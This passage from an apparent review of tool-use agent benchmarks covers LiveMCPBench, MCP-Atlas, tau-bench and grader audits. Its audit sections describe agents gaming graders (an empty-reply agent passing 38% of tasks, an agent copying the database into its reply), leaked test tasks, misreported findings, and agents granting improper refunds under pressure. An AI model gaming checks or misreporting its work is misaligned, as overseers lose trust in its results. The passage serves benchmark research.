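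ToolBench's marketplace had the same kind of overlap, but most of its published scores came from models that were given the right APIs in advance. LiveMCPBench makes the agent search for its tools, while MCP-Atlas gives it a shortlist that includes decoys.

### LiveMCPBench: searching 527 tools

To build LiveMCPBench, Mo and colleagues started from 5,588 server listings in an online marketplace. They removed every server that needs an access key, then filtered out poor ones by hand, which left 70 servers with 527 tools. Anyone can run this collection without signing up for dozens of services, but it probably excludes most business software, such as Slack.

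Three computer science students proposed 300 everyday tasks, such as analysing a spreadsheet or checking share prices, and three others cut these to 95. Each task had to depend on current information and require more than one tool.

The agent starts with only two functions. With `route`, it describes the server and tool it wants and gets back the five closest matches. With `execute`, it runs one of them. The search system ranks tools by

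score = (s_server × s_tool) × max(s_server, s_tool)

where s_server and s_tool measure how similar the agent's description is to those of the server and the tool. A tool that matches at 0.5 on a server that matches at 0.8 scores 0.32. One that matches at 0.65 on both counts scores about 0.27. A strong match on one level can therefore make up for a mediocre one on the other.

An LLM judge, DeepSeek-V3, decides whether each run succeeded. It receives the request, the agent's reply, the record of calls, the tool descriptions and a list of key points that a successful run must cover. Its instructions are to fail any run in which the agent relies on the model's memory when it should have used a tool. But the judge doesn't open the files that the agent creates, and it passed one run in which the agent created the requested file without obtaining the information that belonged in it.

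The judge agreed with people about 80% of the time on runs by two Claude models. The scores are also noisy. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) reports scores from 57.9% to 76.8% across 23 repeats of one set-up.

Mo and colleagues tested twelve models, all from 2025 or earlier. Five of them show the range:

| Model | Tasks passed | Different tools used per task | Searches per task |
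| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 78.9% | 2.71 | 2.98 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 70.5% | 3.40 | 4.35 |
| GPT-5 | 52.6% | 1.77 | 2.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42.1% | 1.01 | 1.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% | 0.99 | 1.35 |

Mo and colleagues conclude that models do better when they actively combine tools. The last two rows also cast doubt on whether every task needs several tools, as was intended. Those two models used about one tool per task, yet passed more than 40% of the tasks. They may have used several tools on the tasks they passed and none on many of the others. Otherwise, some tasks need only one tool or the judge wrongly passed some attempts.

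Half of the errors in the Claude runs were retrieval errors, where the agent asked for a sensible tool and the search system failed to find it. A LiveMCPBench score therefore measures a model together with a search system. Reducing the number of tools returned per search from five to one lowered Claude Sonnet 4's score to 64.2%, but increasing it from five to ten did not raise the score.

The other error types were bad search queries, bad calls and miscellaneous errors, including network timeouts. None of them covers an agent that gets the right results but draws the wrong conclusion, so the error analysis doesn't show how often that happened.

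### MCP-Atlas: a shortlist with decoys

MCP-Atlas has 1,000 tasks on 36 servers with 220 tools. Experts spent an average of 4.6 hours writing each task, and reviewers checked that the requests never name a tool or server. Unlike LiveMCPBench's tasks, these have answers that should stay the same over time. Half the tasks are public, and Scale AI, where most of the researchers work, keeps the rest private.

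For each task, the agent sees between 6 and 37 of the 220 tools, about 15 on average. It needs about four of them, and the rest are distractors from similar categories. The agent still has to choose among the tools it is shown, but it doesn't have to search the full set.

In one published task, a user asks for the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman on controls for online advertising. The user also wants the start date and locality of "our campaign with the biggest engagement rate" among those that began between 2015 and 2023. The agent sees twelve tools. Three are enough:

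1. Search arXiv, an archive of research papers, for the paper.
2. Search the user's Notion workspace for the advertising database.
3. Query that database for the campaign.

The nine distractors include tools for Slack messages, domain names and a separate "memory" store. GLM-4.5 found the paper, then looked for the campaigns in what it called the knowledge graph, where it found only records about construction companies. It told the user it couldn't find any campaign data, although the database was in Notion.

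### Grading an answer claim by claim

Each MCP-Atlas task has a list of factual claims that a correct answer should contain, 4.7 on average. An LLM judge checks the agent's final answer against each claim separately and scores the claim 1, 0.5 or 0. The task's coverage is the average of these scores, and the agent passes if it is at least 0.75.

The advertising task has five claims: the paper's title, its abstract, the fact that three campaigns tie at 15%, their start dates, and their localities. GLM-4.5 got the first two, so its coverage was 0.4 and it failed. The judge gave GPT-5 credit for all five, even though it named one campaign as the top one and mentioned the tie only in a note at the end.

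This is a task-level score, and an agent can earn it with any sequence of calls. A run can also fail when every call is right, because the claims cover the answer. However, the judge doesn't receive the calls, so a correct guess counts as much as a fact that the agent looked up. A false statement doesn't lower the score if no claim covers it.

The pass mark is a bigger problem for measuring synthesis, because an agent can pass with a wrong final answer. Scale AI gives another example of a typical task: find the IPO prices of Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and Google, then work out which was lowest and by what percentage it was below the highest. Suppose the answer key has six claims, one for each price, one for the company with the lowest price and one for the percentage. An agent that gets everything right except the percentage has a coverage of 5/6, or 0.83, which is enough to pass.

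Bandi and colleagues also report results with a pass mark of 0.9, which on a five-claim task requires four fully correct claims and a fifth that is at least partly correct. The pass rate of Muse Spark, a Meta model that led their tests, drops from 82.2% to 71.2%, and that of GPT-5.5 drops from 75.3% to 56.4%. Many answers that passed at the lower mark evidently contained at least one mistake or omission.

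### Scores up to November 2026

The best score on MCP-Atlas has roughly doubled since launch, though the scoring changed along the way:

| When | Leading model | Pass rate | Scoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launch | GPT-5 | 44.5% | original |
| Before April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.3% | original |
| May 2026 | Muse Spark | 82.2% | revised |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 88.1% | revised |

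The first two figures come from Scale AI's announcement of the public release. In April 2026 the company changed the judge, let agents retry after temporary tool errors and replaced the 20-turn limit with a 100-call limit. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 69.8% under the revised rules, so part of the rise in the table comes from the rule changes. Most of it still seems to come from better models, since Muse Spark 1.1 scores 18 points higher than Claude Opus 4.5 under the same rules.

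Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was second on Scale AI's leaderboard in late October, at 87.2%, and Claude Opus 5 was third, at 85.8%. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

Laboratories also publish their own results, which LLM Reference's *MCP-Atlas* page collects. The highest is 89.2%, from a Meta model card. Moonshot reports 84.2% for Kimi K3 on the public half of the tasks, while Scale AI reports 82.3% on all 1,000. Ornith's result for its Ornith-1.5-122B, recorded in November, is 74.6%, also on the public half but with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge.

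Scores depend on both the tasks and the judge. In Bandi and colleagues' tests, 19 of the 20 models scored higher on the public half, by up to 9.6 points. Changing the judge moved a model's score by 2.1 to 4.6 points, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked anywhere from second to fifth depending on the judge. A gap of three or four points between the scores two laboratories report for their own models therefore means very little.

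### When nobody has drawn up the shortlist

How much does a good shortlist help? Suresh Babu and Iyer (2026), in *ToolMenuBench*, tested this in June 2026 by keeping the tasks the same and changing which tools the agent could see. They used invented tools for calendars, email, files and contacts, in collections of 25, 100 and 250. The distractors include:

- near-duplicates, which have similar names or descriptions but do something different
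- premature tools, which the task may need later but not yet
- risky tools, which delete, send or share something

Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8, attempted 30 tasks under each condition. These are the averages for the main test, which mixes all the types of distractor:

| What the agent sees at each step | Tools shown | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 125 | 32.1% |
| The five best keyword matches | 4.8 | 22.1% |
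| The ten best keyword matches | 9.5 | 22.4% |
| Every tool it could call at that point | 26.0 | 24.0% |
| Every tool that may lie on a path to the goal | 26.2 | 24.0% |
| Only what the task needs next | 0.99 | 85.7% |

The last row is weaker evidence for filtering than it looks, because the filter relies on an exact description of what each tool requires and produces, and on knowing the goal in the same terms. It shows the agent only about one tool, which leaves the agent little to choose. I read 85.7% as roughly what these models achieve when they don't have to choose, and the 54-point drop to the first row as the effect of choosing from all the tools. Real servers rarely come with such exact descriptions, and Suresh Babu and Iyer acknowledge that the result depends on having them.

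The keyword filters did worse than showing agents every tool, presumably because they often hid the one the agent needed. They also led agents to call tools before the conditions for using them were met. This happened 0.87 times per task when agents saw only the five best keyword matches, compared with 0.04 times when they saw every tool. An agent that can see a tool for sending an email but not the one for drafting it may try to send the email without a draft.

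Some of the results are hard to explain. Agents did worse with only the callable tools than with all the tools, although the needed tool should have been visible in both cases. Even with the best filter, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 62.2% of the tasks, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 completed all of them. This may have more to do with the mock environment or the format of the calls than with choosing tools.

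Showing agents every tool exposed them to risky tools 207 times per task, compared with 0.71 for the best filter, but these figures count how often a risky tool was displayed, not how often an agent used one. Suresh Babu and Iyer also tested each type of distractor separately, but their published tables give only the best filter's results, between 84% and 91%, so we can't tell whether near-duplicates or risky tools do more harm to an agent that sees every tool.

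### Calling several servers without combining their results

In MCP-Atlas, 98.6% of tasks need tools from at least two servers. Like the number of tools in a ToolBench task, this figure is a poor guide to how much the agent has to combine.

One LiveMCPBench task asks for a PDF report on current trends in WeChat Reading, a Chinese e-book app, with a word cloud. The annotated solution is a chain:

1. Get the current trends.
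2. Make a word cloud from the top-ranked books.
3. Create a Word document.
4. Write the report in it.
5. Convert it to PDF.

The agent has to find all these tools among 527 and pass each result to the next one, which is hard. But all the information comes from the first step. The other tools only draw, write or convert, so the agent never has a second source to compare with the first.

The advertising task from MCP-Atlas uses two sources, arXiv and Notion, but the agent only has to report what it finds in each. The user connects the two requests by mentioning "ad locality", but the campaign's start date and locality don't depend on the paper. The hardest part is noticing the three-way tie between campaigns, which are all in the same database.

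The share-price question does require combining results, since no single price shows which company's was lowest. It might also require reconciling them, if one source adjusts an old price for later share splits and another doesn't. MCP-Atlas therefore makes both demands, but Bandi and colleagues don't report how many tasks resemble the share-price question and how many resemble the advertising one. They also instruct task writers to produce unambiguous tasks with stable answers, which makes grading fairer but discourages tasks in which credible sources disagree. Using MCP doesn't require this restriction, since InfoMosaic-Bench's multi-source questions also use MCP tools.

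The failures give some indirect evidence. Bandi and colleagues used a language model to assign a main cause to each of about 6,900 failed runs. It attributed 36.7% to tool use, such as wrong arguments or not calling any tool, and the rest to reasoning. Multiplying each model's failure rate by the share of its failures with a given cause shows how two pairs of models changed from one version to the next:

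| Model | All tasks failed | Failed by stopping early | Failed by faulty synthesis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% | 8.4% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.9% | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.4% | 12.2% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 24.7% | 0.9% | 4.9% |

The newer models almost never stop early, but they fail more often through faulty synthesis. Bandi and colleagues suggest that agents now keep working to the end of the task, then combine what they found incorrectly or misreport it. This seems plausible, since an agent that gives up halfway never gets far enough to make that mistake.

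However, "faulty synthesis" here covers more than failures to combine sources. It includes any run in which the agent had the right results but combined or interpreted them wrongly, and the definition's example is averaging the wrong column of a single table. The counts also leave out agents that drew a wrong conclusion but still reached 75% coverage. The true rate of failure at combining sources could therefore be higher or lower than the figures in the last column.

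## Audits of the answer keys and graders

All the scores given so far depend on a grader judging each run correctly. Since 2025 several groups have checked whether graders do, most often on τ-bench's airline domain, which has only 50 tasks, few enough for a person to read them all. A false pass raises an agent's score by crediting it with a task it didn't complete, while a false fail lowers the score by rejecting a task it did complete.

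### Passing by doing nothing

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested τ-bench with an agent that returns only empty replies. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o.

In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer wants something that the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct final database is the same as the original. A polite refusal and an empty reply both leave the database unchanged. Only 6% of the retail tasks are of this kind.

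The empty agent does nothing in every trial, so its pass^k, the benchmark's measure of consistency, is 38% for every k. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass^4 on the early airline leaderboard was lower, at 22.5%.

Zhu and colleagues say this flaw overestimates performance by 38%, but that is the most it could add to a score, not the typical amount. An agent that refuses an impossible task for the right reason should pass. GPT-4o scored below 38% overall, so it must have made forbidden changes in at least some of the impossible tasks.

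They also built an agent that exploits the grader's simple text match by copying the contents of the database into its reply. It scored 40%. The extra two points come from a single airline task, so this loophole matters much less than the other one.

In June 2025, UIUC Kang Lab announced a patch in its code repository, *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, that stops the empty agent from scoring 38%. (The page gives the year as 2024, evidently by mistake.) To fix the problem, the grader has to require something besides matching databases, such as a lookup or an explicit refusal, because the databases are already identical.

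The checklist itself covers three things:

- Task validity: an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability that the task is meant to test.
- Outcome validity: a pass means that the agent really completed the task.
- Reporting: the developers disclose known flaws and help readers interpret the scores.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks for agents. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The checklist recommends publishing baselines for comparison. Running an empty agent as a baseline costs almost nothing and would have exposed the τ-bench problem before release.

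### Answer keys that break the rules

The next audit came from Amazon in December 2025. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) mainly proposes a safeguard for actions that change data, but it also reports a manual review of every airline and retail task in τ-bench.

In one retail task, a customer wants to exchange an item for the cheapest version. The policy requires the new item to be a different option of the same product.

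| | Item sent back | New item |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original key | 8069050545 | 8069050545 |
| Corrected key | 8069050545 | 3609437808 |

The original answer key exchanges the item for itself, so an agent that finds and orders the cheapest alternative fails because its final database state differs from the key's.

In an airline task, a customer complains about a delay but doesn't want to change or cancel the flight. The policy allows compensation only after a change or cancellation, yet the answer key includes a $150 certificate. An agent is therefore marked wrong for following the policy and correct for issuing the certificate.

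Cuadron and colleagues estimate that errors like these limited scores to about 70% in the airline domain and 92% in retail. They also found that 31 of the 50 airline scripts and 53 of the 115 retail scripts left out necessary details. For example, a script might have the customer pay with "the credit card" when two are on file and the answer key accepts only one.

The corrected version, τ-bench Verified, has new keys and fuller scripts. It also accepts several outcomes where more than one is reasonable, such as a booking with either no bags or three free ones. Some corrections let the agent make two unrelated changes in either order, and others remove a calculation from the key. Neither kind should change a grade if the grader compares only final databases.

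The corrections still had a large effect on scores. These are averages over three runs, without the safeguard:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, Verified | Retail, original | Retail, Verified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 went from last to first on the airline tasks. The original gaps were small enough to be noise, but a 20-point lead over Qwen3-Thinking is harder to explain that way, so the faulty tasks had apparently obscured a real difference. GPT-5 gained 33.6 points, more than the roughly 30 it could have lost to wrong keys, so the clearer scripts probably helped too.

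### Leaving the faulty tasks out

Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs agents on many benchmarks under common conditions, excluded the faulty airline tasks instead of correcting them. HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known issues in 24 of the 50 tasks, and its *τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives scores for the other 26. The reasons for exclusion include wrong passenger details in the key and flight dates that had already passed. HAL cites SABER, which lists the same number of airline corrections, so HAL's count may not be independent.

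The highest accuracy is 58.8% on all 50 tasks and 83.1% on the 26 clean tasks. The average accuracy of the 13 agents on each page rises from 44% to 62%. If both pages cover the same agents, those agents must have passed about a quarter of their attempts at the 24 excluded tasks.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues provide a more independent check in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), because they discovered Amazon's audit only after finishing their own. They wrote rules for recognizing a faulty task, based on airline tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time or that stronger models failed more often than weaker ones. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then applied the rules to records of failed runs, and the researchers checked each task themselves.

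They judged 25 of the 50 tasks to be flawed:

- In nine, the key contradicted the policy.
- In eight, the customer's instructions were ambiguous.
- In eight, the database or the grading contained an error.

Without these tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Kirgis and colleagues call the original score under-elicited, meaning that it understates what the agents can do.

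The two figures also imply that the agents' pass^5 on the flawed tasks was about 1.6%. If no agent had passed a flawed task in all five attempts, dropping those tasks, half of the total, would have exactly doubled the score from 20.0% to 40.0%. The actual starting score was slightly above 20.0%. On the tasks in HAL's similar list, agents passed about a quarter of single attempts. Passing a flawed task once seems to be partly luck, such as interpreting an ambiguous request the way the answer key does, and agents are rarely that lucky in all five attempts.

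The corrected score of 40.0% is probably a little too high. Searching for faults among the tasks that agents fail, then removing the faulty ones, raises the average even if every removal is justified. The rules also required the two models to stop once they saw that a run had passed, so the search could find false fails but not false passes. In 13 of the 25 remaining tasks, the customer pushes the agent to break the policy. If the right response to many of these is to change nothing, the cleaned set may reward an empty agent even more than the original did.

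The list of flawed tasks also depends on who draws it up:

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Of these, also flagged by Kirgis and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cuadron and colleagues | 24 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 |

The two human audits agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks. This is good evidence that a large share of the tasks are faulty, but whether the other nine are faulty is a matter of judgment. The models found nearly everything the Princeton team did, but they also flagged 9 to 12 tasks that the team considered sound, so they are more useful for suggesting tasks to check than for deciding which ones to drop.

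Kirgis and colleagues also used their logs to see why agents failed the sound tasks. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade when a customer persisted. That difference would matter to an airline, but it isn't visible in the scores.

Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* reports that in December 2025 the team withdrew every result from one scaffold, the software that prompts a model and runs its calls. The scaffold showed the model worked examples before each task, and some of those examples were tasks from the test. A leak like this should only raise scores. The grader can't detect it, because a copied solution produces the same correct database as an original one.

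### The maintainers' fixes

τ²-bench kept the airline and retail tasks, faults included, until τ³-bench corrected many of them in March 2026. Barres and colleagues list more than 75 task fixes in their code repository and credit the analysis in SABER. The maintainers removed wrong actions from the keys, clarified ambiguous instructions and fixed impossible constraints. They also added missing fallbacks, which tell the simulated customer what to do if the agent can't grant the original request. Sierra adds that other fixes came from outside contributors, including several from Anthropic.

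Correcting the answer keys was a good response, but it makes older scores harder to compare with newer ones. Leading models now routinely pass more than 80% of the airline tasks. If the old keys limited scores to about 70%, no model could have done that before the fixes. Some of the improvement in scores since 2025 therefore comes from the corrected keys.

### Four benchmarks against human reviewers

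The audits above cover one benchmark. In July 2026 Vaghasiya and colleagues published a broader one, which Liu and Han cite in their work on BFCL. Three reviewers read the records of 496 runs, including every call and result, and decided whether the agent had done what the user wanted. They disagreed with the official grade in 92 cases:

| Benchmark | Model tested | Runs reviewed | Wrong grades, according to the reviewers |
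| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BFCL V4 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| τ²-bench | Kimi K2.6 | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas | MiniMax-M2.7 | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| LiveMCPBench | MiniMax-M2.7 | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |
| Total | | 496 | 92 (18.5%) |

The paper gives the direction of the errors only for τ²-bench, where the grader wrongly failed eight runs and wrongly passed three. These errors lowered Kimi K2.6's score by a net five runs out of 112, or 4.5 percentage points.

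For BFCL, the reviewers examined 50 multi-turn conversations, 25 of which had failed. In 20 of the failures, the simulated services ended up in a different state from the reference. Some mismatches were real mistakes, such as a missing action, while others came from punctuation or details unrelated to the request.

One of the τ²-bench false passes resembles the empty agent's. A customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without making the return. The key didn't require any change to the database, so the run passed. The reviewers called this a failure, but the right answer may be less clear. Cuadron and colleagues had corrected a similar retail task, involving two orders and a refund dispute, by deleting the return from the key and keeping the transfer. If it is the same task, the two audits disagree about whether the agent should have made the return.

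### $708 or $1,628

The most instructive false fail concerns a customer who wants to cancel two flight reservations, XEHM4B and 59XX6W, and asks what any other upcoming flights cost in total. The customer has two other reservations:

| Reservation | Cost |
| --- | --- |
| 7WPL39 | $402 |
| 3EMQJ6 | $306 |
| Total | $708 |

The agent made all five expected calls, left the database in the correct final state, and gave the total as $708. The run failed because the grader required the text "1628" in the agent's messages. Vaghasiya and colleagues explain that the $1,628 includes the reservations the customer was canceling, which would account for the other $920.

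In this small example of combining results, the agent had to collect the prices, decide which reservations still counted and add them up. It did so correctly but was marked as failing because whoever wrote the answer key had made a mistake in the same task. A grader that checked only the calls would have passed this run.

Amazon's corrections include a task about XEHM4B, probably the same one. Cuadron and colleagues changed the cabin the agent must upgrade the customer to before canceling, but their explanation doesn't mention the total. An audit can evidently fix one fault in a task and miss another.

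Vaghasiya and colleagues list this example under "τ²-Bench Retail", although it involves flights, which are not part of the retail domain. Either the 112 runs mix the retail and airline domains, or the example is mislabeled. Either way, it would be unwise to quote 9.8% as the error rate for retail.

### How much weight the audit can bear

The audit covers one model per benchmark, and error rates depend on the model. A grader can wrongly fail only runs that succeeded, so a model that rarely succeeds will have few false fails. The τ²-bench figure also comes from a different model than the other three, so ranking the benchmarks by error rate is risky. The samples are also small, so the gap between 9.8% and 13.5% could easily be due to chance, and 200 runs cover only a small part of BFCL.

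The reviewers spent 89 hours in total, or about 11 minutes per run. If all three read the record of every run, each spent less than four minutes per run on average. That may be enough for a single function call, but it seems short for a long conversation that must follow a policy several pages long.

The researchers also introduce a rival benchmark, Tool-Veritas, and the first two authors work at CoreThink AI. Tool-Veritas first checks facts about the simulated system, such as whether a file exists. A language model then judges only what these checks can't cover, such as the wording of a confirmation, and it can't overrule a failed check. The design is sensible and addresses the problem of agents that claim to have done something they haven't.

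Tool-Veritas agreed with human judgment on 401 of 420 runs (95.5%), compared with 69% to 90% for the other four benchmarks. But its tasks are fairly easy, and people judged 365 of the 420 runs successful. A grader that passed every run would have agreed with them 87% of the time, as often as MCP-Atlas and more often than BFCL. Tool-Veritas also marked as failures all 55 runs that people judged unsuccessful, which is better evidence for it than the overall agreement rate. In all 19 disagreements, it failed a run that people had judged successful. Vaghasiya and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks and models differ too much for a controlled comparison.

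### One set-up, 23 scores

The 23 LiveMCPBench reruns, with scores from 57.9% to 76.8%, come from the same paper. Their standard deviation is more useful than the range, which looks dramatic but tends to widen as researchers add runs. The standard deviation is 5.4 points, which implies that two runs of the same agent would differ by about 6 points on average.

The judge adds to the variation in scores in two ways. OpenBench, the evaluation software used for these runs, uses a language model to write new criteria for each task on every run and then grade the run against them. It uses the human-written steps for each task only as a backup. The judge was also GPT-4.1 mini, which is weaker than the benchmark's recommended model, so other set-ups may be steadier.

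The agent also started over in every run, so the results don't show how much of the variation comes from the judge. Measuring that would require grading the same recorded runs repeatedly.

Chance on individual tasks may not explain all of the variation either. If the agent had the same 69.4% chance of passing each of the 95 tasks, independently, the standard deviation would be 4.7 points. Some tasks are surely easier than others, which would lower it further. The observed standard deviation is higher, which may mean that something affects many tasks in a run at once, perhaps a server outage, but 23 runs are too few to be sure.

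Either way, a small gap on this benchmark is weak evidence that one model is better than another. In Mo and colleagues' results, Claude Sonnet 4 led Claude Opus 4 by 8.4 points. If their set-up was as noisy as this one, a gap that size between two single runs could well be due to chance.

### When people disagree too

These audits treat human judgment as correct. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested how far people agree with each other as well as with the graders. The study has 2,160 runs of τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks. Two people labeled 120 of them without seeing the answer key or any grader's verdict, then discussed their disagreements and settled on final labels. The table shows how two graders compared with the final labels on whether the agent had handled the request correctly, with the results weighted to represent all the runs:

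| Grader | Agreement with people | False passes | False fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| τ²-bench's own | 81.8% | 7.0% | 11.2% |
| LLM judge without the answer key | 58.4% | 39.9% | 1.8% |

Before their discussion, the two people agreed on 84.2% of the runs, so the benchmark's grader agrees with people almost as often as people agree with each other. Some of the 18.5% in the July audit is probably disagreement about what counts as success rather than grader error.

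Nearly all of the LLM judge's mistakes were passing runs that should have failed. In 11 of the labeled runs, the agent changed the database when the policy required it not to. The judge passed all 11, while τ²-bench's grader failed them. Im also tried a much stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, which passed six of them. With the policy document in its prompt, it failed all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 runs that people considered correct in every respect. Adding an LLM judge to catch what a database check misses is therefore difficult.

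τ²-bench's grade matched the human labels for policy compliance 65.3% of the time. Labeling every run compliant would have matched them 68.8% of the time. The two human labelers also found compliance hard to judge, agreeing on 65% of the runs at first and 74% after clarifying the criteria. Im cites a study of the airline tasks by Rabinovich and colleagues, in which 8% to 17% of the calls that changed the database broke the policy even though the final state was correct.

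The study is limited because the two people were Im and a colleague, and the agents, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, are well behind current models.

### Which errors raise scores and which lower them

These audits mostly found faults that lower scores, including wrong answer keys, ambiguous scripts, and checks that accept only one exact text or state. The faults that raise scores are checks that count an unchanged database as success, required text that an agent can supply by listing everything, leaked test tasks, and judges that accept the agent's claims as true. An answer key that breaks the policy lowers the scores of agents that follow the policy and raises the scores of agents that break it too.

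The net effect depends on how good the agent is. If an agent really succeeds in a share s of its runs, its expected score is

score = s × (1 − f) + (1 − s) × p

where f is the share of successful runs that the grader fails and p is the share of unsuccessful runs that it passes. In Im's data, people judged 56.8% of the runs successful. That makes f about 0.20 (11.2/56.8) and p about 0.16 (7.0/43.2). With those rates, two agents would score as follows:

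| Real success rate | Score |
| --- | --- |
| 30% | 35% |
| 90% | 74% |

The weak agent gains 5 points, the strong one loses 16, and the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 39. The error rates will differ between agents, and f must be lower on the corrected tasks, since some models now score above 80%. But the pattern should hold for any grader that makes both kinds of error, because as models improve, they lose more points to false fails and gain fewer from false passes.

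False fails are also easier to find than false passes. When every strong model fails the same task, somebody eventually checks the answer key, and Kirgis and colleagues used this pattern to choose which tasks to examine. Few people investigate a success. Finding false passes requires reading runs that passed, which only the last two audits did systematically.

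## How correct calls relate to finished tasks

Suppose a task takes n calls, a model gets each one right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task. The chance of finishing is then

success = p^n

| Calls the model gets right | 5-call task | 10-call task | 20-call task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Two models with nearly equal scores on a call-level test could therefore differ a lot in how many tasks they finish. On a ten-call task, raising the share of correct calls from 95% to 99% increases the completion rate by about 30 percentage points.

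The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and equally likely at every call, that the model can't fix them, and that correct calls are enough to complete the task. Several studies show where these assumptions hold and where they don't.

### Writing all the calls in advance

The formula should work best when a model writes all its calls before seeing any results, because it has no chance to notice a mistake. *Live API-Bench* (Elder, Murthi and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models this way on questions about 11 databases. In one version, the model has seven general functions, such as filtering and sorting, and needs 2.7 calls and 3.3 arguments on average. In another, each question needs only one specialised function, which the model has to find among about 125.

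They scored the choice of functions and the arguments separately, using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missing items. For a rough prediction of completed tasks, we can raise the function score to the power of the average number of calls, raise the argument score to the power of the average number of arguments, and multiply the two:

| Model | Functions | Function F1 | Argument F1 | Predicted completion | Actual completion |
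| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-72B | general | 0.71 | 0.61 | 8% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | specialised | 0.66 | 0.82 | 50% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | general | 0.65 | 0.67 | 8% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | specialised | 0.57 | 0.76 | 39% | 31% |

F1 isn't a probability, and the prediction is worse for some other models. Mixtral-8x22B's scores on the general functions also imply a completion rate of 8%, but it completed only 2% of the tasks. Still, compounding explains most of why Qwen2.5-72B completed 47% of the tasks in one version and 6% in the other, even though it chose functions slightly better in the latter.

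When Elder and colleagues gave four of the models each result before the next call, Qwen2.5-72B's completion rate with the general functions rose from 6% to 14%, and GPT-4o's from 3% to 15%. Some of this gain may come from an easier output format, since many of the original failures were formatting errors.

### Values that go wrong along the chain

Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Benchmarking*, tested longer chains with FuncBenchGen, a program that invents functions with meaningless names for each test. The model has to find the value of one variable, and works out from the schemas which function supplies the input for which. A function with a wrong input returns a random number instead of an error, so nothing warns the model. These are the success rates, averaged over different numbers of distractors and different chain shapes:

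| Model | 5 required calls | 10 required calls | 20 required calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 72.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.5% | 14.4% | 6.0% |

If the chance of getting each call right stayed constant, doubling the number of calls would square the success rate. GPT-5 should then have scored 53% on ten calls, but it scored 38%. Its ten-call score predicts 14.6% on twenty calls, almost exactly its actual score. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than predicted on ten calls and better on twenty.

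How the calls depended on each other mattered as much as how many there were. GPT-5 solved nearly 90% of the ten-call tasks when nine of the calls fed directly into the last one, but less than 30% when the longest chain of dependent calls was of medium length. Both kinds of task needed ten calls, so the difference must come from keeping track of intermediate values.

The errors fit this explanation. GPT-5 made 6,054 faulty calls, and none of them named a nonexistent function or had the wrong number of arguments. In 80% of them, it used a value it hadn't yet obtained, and in the rest, it used a wrong value for something it had already looked up. In one run, its ninth call used the result of an irrelevant function, although its fifth had returned the correct value.

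*Getting the Parameters Right* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested seven frontier models on cloud-network functions. Only 2.1% of the failed calls broke the schema. The others had the right form but a wrong value, so a schema check would have missed them.

Maekawa and colleagues then changed the functions to repeat all the values obtained so far, including wrong ones. This gave the models no new information, but GPT-5's success rate on five-call tasks with closely related distractors rose from 62.5% to 81.3%. Two of the other models gained little or got slightly worse. A call-level test that supplies every value in the user's message doesn't test whether a model can keep track of values from earlier calls.

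### A grader can make every mistake look fatal

Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, separated the new errors a model makes at each step from the effects of its earlier errors. In their tasks, each function returns a number, and whether that number is odd or even determines which function comes next. They tested each model twice, once with the history corrected before every step and once with the model's own uncorrected history.

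On six-step tasks, Llama 3.1 8B got 57% of calls right with a corrected history and 18% with its own. For ALLaM-2 7B, the figures were 48% and 15%. By this measure, earlier mistakes reduced the number of correct calls by about 70% for both models.

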